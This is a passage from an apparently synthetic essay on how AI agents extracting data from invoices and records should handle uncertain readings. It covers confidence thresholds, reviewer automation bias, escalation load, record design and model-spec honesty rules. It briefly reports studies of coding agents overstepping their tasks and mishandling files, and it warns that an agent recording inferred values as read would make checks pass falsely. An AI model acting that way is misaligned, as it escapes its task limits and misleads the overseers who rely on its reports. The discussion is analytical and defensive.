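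The overall rate hides differences between villages. In five villages, 96.0 to 98.9 percent of the quick-checked pages were correct, although three of these five had fewer than 60 such pages. The researchers had chosen the 0.99 threshold after seeing some of the test villages, so they also used Learn-then-Test to set a threshold on 14 other villages, aiming for at most 1 percent errors. The resulting threshold was 0.989, and five test villages again fell short of 99 percent. The method treats pages as independent, but pages from one village share handwriting and register style. Munim and colleagues advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing its quick-checked pages.

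The rule hardly helps with the full ownership records. These include the owners' names and addresses, which are about 150 characters of handwriting. Some token in them almost always falls below 0.99, so nearly every record gets a full review. If the rule were applied to the numeric fields alone, 51 percent of the pages would pass, and 98.9 percent of those would be correct.

In a timing study, four operators each processed 30 pages of each kind. They typed half from the scan, as in current practice, and checked drafts of the other half. The table shows how many times faster checking was than typing.

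| | Index pages | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Quick check | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Full review | 2.9 | 1.9 |

On index pages, most of the time saved came from having a draft, not from the confidence rule, since even fully reviewed pages took about a third of the typing time. The rule mattered more for full records, where the quick check covered only the numeric fields. Accuracy did not fall on either kind of page. On index pages, 56 of 60 typed pages and 59 of 60 checked drafts were right in every field. On full records, 14 of 60 typed pages and 37 of 60 checked drafts were. These counts are low because one different character in the long owner text made a page count as wrong.

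The study can't show whether people catch errors in a quick check, because at an error rate of 0.7 percent, there would be only about a one in ten chance that any of the 16 index pages on that route contained an error. Munim and colleagues did not measure whether, after months of use, reviewers start approving drafts without looking at them.

### How well people catch plausible errors

People who review machine output often miss its errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors (PCMedProject, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, and physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*,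 2025). Yet 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Reviewers can also do worse with a wrong suggestion than with a right one, an effect called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, while very experienced readers dropped from 82 to 46 percent. In an older study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

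Comparing a number with a page, which none of these reviewers did, should be easier than judging a mammogram, and the land-record operators did it well. The catch rate for misread fields could therefore be much higher than the 25 to 35 percent in the physician study, but the studies here don't measure it. If the rate were that low, the threshold for a loss of 100 and a review cost of 2 would fall from 0.98 to between 0.92 and 0.94, and a value with a 6 percent chance of being wrong would still have about a 4 percent chance after a clerk approved it.

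Pointing reviewers to doubtful places may not help if the confidence scores are poor. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, had 36 people correct speech transcripts while listening to the recording. Participants removed about half of the errors whether the program underlined no words, about 4 percent of them or 13 to 21 percent. They were more likely to edit underlined words than others when few were underlined, but when many were, the difference was not statistically significant and they rated the marking as more irritating than helpful. Across nine speech recognition programs, only about half of the flagged words were errors, even at the best threshold for each transcript. The participants could not replay the audio, so a clerk with a written page and more time might make better use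 of such marks.

Marking doubtful values cannot reveal missing ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafts, where a reviewer can look up a fabricated citation but can find an overlooked precedent only by repeating the research.

### Does escalation overload people?

The usual objection to escalating every doubtful input is that people stop reading the requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers who tire to argue that more escalations can produce worse outcomes. Suppose 40 of a day's invoices are wrong. The 50 most doubtful include 30 of these, and the 500 most doubtful include 39. A clerk who reads the 50 carefully and catches 90 percent of the errors stops 27 wrong invoices. If the same clerk rushes through the 500 and catches 40 percent, the clerk stops about 16.

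Evidence from software agents shows that human review does not always stop an agent's mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted without a prompt, and some users had chosen this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40 percent of the prompts in which it was overstepping its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue and should not count as a sign of growing trust.

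Fatigue doesn't fully explain how people review agents' actions, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. Asking people less often doesn't always improve oversight. In the permission experiment, participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they came up.

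The objection is a good argument against escalating on input confidence alone, but not against escalating by expected loss. In the example above, looking only at the fields that affect the decision cut the share of escalated invoices from 64 to 14 percent, before any rescan or second reading. A company can also rank the remaining invoices. If staff time is short, the best order is by expected loss prevented per minute of review. An invoice with a 1 percent chance of an error that would cost 2,000 should come before one with a 10 percent chance of an error that would cost 50, even though the agent is more confident about the first. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the main US food-assistance programme, uses a rougher version of this order. Its reviewers start with the kind of error that has cost the most in the past, and it assumes that they correct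 80 percent of the real errors they see.

Even a well-ranked queue can be too long for the staff to review. Lonkar treats staff capacity as a hard limit alongside the maximum error rate. If no threshold satisfies both, the company should not automate the task, and it should not relax the threshold after seeing the test results. It would have to hire more reviewers, improve the scans or go back to typing.

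Better selection also doesn't keep reviewers alert. On the quick route in the land-record system, a reviewer would see about one wrong page in 142, and it is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers accept known machine errors and how often they change correct values. Planting a few errors in the queue would measure the first rate, which the cost rule needs anyway.

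For the few fields where an error would be very expensive, the company can have a clerk type the value instead of approving the program's reading. *FlowExtract* (2026) argues that people are better at filling gaps in a reliable draft than at finding errors among plausible values, so an extraction system should leave out what it is unsure of. A clerk who has to type a missing account number must look at the page. The program can then compare the typed number with its own hidden reading and ask for another look if they differ. This is double data entry, which *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* describes as far superior to visual checking in clinical research. If the program is wrong 6 percent of the time and the clerk 1 percent, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 6 cases out of 10,000, and an error passes unnoticed only if they also make the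 same mistake. They are most likely to do so when the page misleads both of them, for example when a smudge looks like a 3.

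## What should an agent record and say about a doubtful input?

For each extracted value, an agent should record what the page shows and where, how the agent obtained the value, and what else the text could say. It should tell the user only about doubts that could change what the user does, and it should name the doubtful item. For example, it should write "Check the first digit of the total" rather than "91 percent confident", so that a clerk knows what to check.

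### What a record should hold

Lonkar separates three versions of a value. The verbatim text is what the page shows, including signs and separators. The canonical value is the same content in a standard form. The business interpretation is what the value means, for instance that an amount is a debit. If an invoice contains "1.250,00 EUR", a program can use a stated rule for European number formats to convert it to 1250.00 and a currency code. A program that applied the American rule might record 1.25, and a reviewer who had only that number could not see where the mistake came from.

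In one of Lonkar's examples, a bank statement shows a payroll payment as "(480,000.00)" in the debit column. Suppose the agent treats it as money received. The program may have missed the brackets, read them without converting them to a minus sign, or taken the amount from the wrong column. A record of the verbatim text, the converted value and the column shows which of these happened.

The record also needs a status. Lonkar warns against storing an empty string for every missing value, because values can be missing for different reasons that call for different responses. The table shows this for a purchase order number.

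| Status | What the page shows | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A legible number | Use it |
| Ambiguous | A number with one digit that could be a 3 or an 8 | Rescan, or ask someone about that digit |
| Illegible | Ink in the right place but no readable digits | Find another copy |
| Absent | An empty box | Ask the supplier |
| Not applicable | An electricity bill, which has no purchase order | Nothing |
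| Inferred | An empty box, but an email about the delivery gives a number | Confirm that the email concerns this invoice |

In Lonkar's framework, a plausible value inferred from context does not count as a successful transcription, even if it is right. This is a sensible rule for grading a reading program, but an agent paying an invoice needs the right amount, however it gets it. If the total is illegible but the page clearly shows 7,000 net and 1,400 tax, adding them is probably more reliable than guessing the smudged digits.

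The agent should still label the 8,400 as inferred. If it records the figure as read, a later check that net plus tax equals the total will pass automatically, because the agent got the total by adding them. The log would then show a reading and an arithmetic check that agree, although the agent never read the total. With the label, a program can skip the check or look for other evidence, such as the purchase order.

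### A location and a confidence that say what they refer to

A location lets a reviewer find the value on the page, but the location can be wrong. P M and colleagues used a small model to mark values. It initially found the right place for 42 percent of fields on familiar kinds of document. Further training raised this to 85 percent, but the trained model reached only 59 and 70 percent on two unfamiliar forms. A reviewer who is sent to the wrong location may reject a correct value or approve a wrong one that matches a nearby figure. The record therefore needs a separate confidence for the location, as in their system, which also checks each location by running OCR inside the marked area and comparing the text with the value.

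An agent should record what each confidence score refers to. A score of 0.94 could be the probability that one digit, the whole total or the total's location is correct. Lonkar points out that high confidence in the characters of an amount does not show that the amount is a debit. The agent should also record which documents the developers used to calibrate the score, and whether the score already takes account of the supplier's past invoices. In the earlier example, the probability of 3,200 was either 0.94 or 0.64, depending on whether it took account of that history.

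Xia and colleagues add that a score good enough for deciding what to check first may not be stable enough for accepting fields automatically.

Some reading programs report no confidence score. Lonkar says the record should show the score as unavailable, not as zero. A rule that escalates low scores would send every field from such a program to a clerk if the software filled in zeros, and none if it ignored the missing scores.

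The agent also needs a record for the whole document so that it can report missing rows and pages. It could note that the file has two pages although the footer reads "page 1 of 3", or that the table has 40 rows on the page and 38 in the output. When a clerk corrects a value, the record should keep the original reading beside the correction. Lonkar would also log the time of the correction and the reason for it.

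### One record and two messages

Here is a record for the invoice with the smudged first digit.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Field | Total due |
| Verbatim text | One smudged digit, then ",200.00" |
| Status | Ambiguous |
| Possible readings | 3,200.00 (probability 0.94) or 8,200.00 (0.06) |
| Value in use | 3,200.00 US dollars |
| Location | Page 1, bottom right, with coordinates and a cropped image |
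| Confidence in the location | 0.99 |
| What the 0.94 refers to | That the first digit on the page is a 3 |
| Basis of the 0.94 | Version 4 of the reading program, calibrated on 600 checked invoices, with the supplier's past totals taken into account |
| Checks | None possible, because the invoice has no line items |

The approval limit is 4,000, and the agent applies the rule correctly 97 percent of the time. It could send the clerk either of these messages:

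- "This invoice probably needs no approval. Confidence: 91 percent."
- "The first digit of the total on page 1 is smudged. It is probably a 3, which makes the total $3,200, and no approval is needed. If it is an 8, the total is $8,200 and a manager must approve it. Please check the digit."

Both messages are accurate. To act on the first, the clerk has to reread the invoice and the policy to find out what might be wrong. With the second, the clerk has to check only one digit, and confirming that it is a 3 removes about two-thirds of the doubt.

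The second message leaves out the 3 percent chance that the agent has misapplied the rule, so a clerk who confirms the digit may think the matter is settled. It also suggests an answer, which makes automation bias more likely. For a large payment, the agent could show the cropped image and ask for the digit without saying what it expects.

If the limit were 10,000, the agent should keep the same record but mention the smudge only in a message about the payment, not in one about approval.

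### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 organizes this guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

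Earlier versions came closer to addressing doubtful inputs. The February 2025 version included a default called "Express uncertainty", whose rule of thumb was that a model should mention a doubt that would or should affect what the user does. The message that names the smudged digit follows this rule.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told a model to ask the user for authorization or avoid using a tool if it is unsure whether the tool is trustworthy. That passage is about protecting sensitive information, not misread text. OpenAI also suggested that future systems might record where information came from in a format that programs can check, which is close to an extraction record.

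OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update to the Model Spec added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant and expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also says Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be more sceptical of unreliable websites.

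None of these passages addresses misread documents, so an agent could follow all of them and still mislead a clerk. If the reading program's score is lost before it reaches the agent, as in the earlier pipeline example, the agent has no doubt to disclose about the total. The advice on trusted tools doesn't help either, because a silent error gives no clear evidence of a fault. Honesty rules for the model can only work here if the developer makes sure the reading program's uncertainty reaches it.

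### Older ways of giving two ratings

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have long given two ratings to a single statement. Three of their rating systems are well documented, though none separates input uncertainty exactly from reasoning uncertainty.

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code around the time of the Second World War, and NATO forces still use a version of it. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) rates the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) rates the information. F and 6 are for sources and information, respectively, that nobody can judge, so an unknown source gets a different grade from a bad one. Lonkar's rule about unavailable confidence scores makes the same distinction.

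For an invoice, the letter could rate how reliably the reading program has read similar documents, and the number could rate how well the total fits the purchase order. If a usually reliable program reads a total of 3,200 on an invoice for an $8,200 order, that total might be rated B5. Both ratings describe the input, so the code cannot record doubt about whether the agent applied the approval rule correctly.

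Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. It gives each likelihood term a percentage range. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 percent. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them.

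But the directive allows analysts to base their confidence on both their evidence and their logic, so a low rating could come from poor sources or a weak argument. The clerk's 91 percent is ambiguous in the same way. Another of the directive's standards comes closer to separating input from reasoning, because it requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments.

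The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also uses two scales. Authors choose one of five confidence levels based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they may add a likelihood term, such as "very likely" for at least 90 percent. The panel's 2010 guidance note also suggests that when one finding depends on another, authors consider rating the cause and the effect separately, even if the cause is very uncertain. An invoice agent does the same when it reports a 94 percent chance that the total is 3,200 and a 97 percent chance that no approval is needed if that total is correct.

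### Do people keep two ratings apart?

The evidence from the Admiralty code is mostly discouraging. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), a study for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that raters mostly gave matching grades, such as B with 2 or C with 3. The second grade therefore usually added little to the first. This doesn't prove that raters confused the two scales, since reliable sources do tend to send true reports. In *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (1975), Samet asked army officers how likely rated reports were to be true. The officers gave more weight to the information's rating than to the source's.

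Friedman and Zeckhauser had more encouraging results in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018). They split confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how much the judgment might change with new information. In a survey experiment, each part distinctly influenced how national security professionals evaluated a decision. In a second experiment, inexperienced forecasters could also tell the parts apart. The results may differ from those of the Admiralty studies because each part had a concrete meaning, whereas readers of a letter grade have to work out what is wrong with the source.

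Readers can misunderstand even one verbal rating. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's likelihood terms (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, 2014). People generally interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Printing the number range beside each term reduced the problem.

None of these experiments used extracted documents. Unlike most readers of intelligence reports, an invoice clerk can look at the original page.

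### Recording both doubts and showing one

These results support the objection that two ratings can confuse readers. A message such as "input confidence 0.94, reasoning confidence 0.97" would probably help few clerks, and some would average the figures or look only at the lower one.

The objection applies much less to keeping both figures in the record, where programs, developers and auditors can use them. The agent can then choose what to show. The message about the smudged digit contains only a fact about the page and how it affects the decision, so the clerk has no rating scales to confuse.

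If an agent reports only one doubt, the clerk may take its silence about the other as reassurance. The IPCC's guidance addresses this problem by letting authors who state a probability leave out their confidence level only if it is high or very high. A company could likewise let its agent leave out doubt about its reasoning if the chance of a reasoning error is below 5 percent, and tell its clerks about this rule. In the invoice example the chance is 3 percent, so the agent would mention only the doubtful digit.

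This convention needs a reliable figure for reasoning uncertainty, and an agent's own confidence in its reasoning is often a poor guide. The company could instead use the error rate it has measured on similar invoices with correct inputs. If that rate is above 5 percent, for example because the policy doesn't say whether tax counts towards the limit, the agent should ask both whether the first digit is a 3 and whether the limit applies before or after tax.
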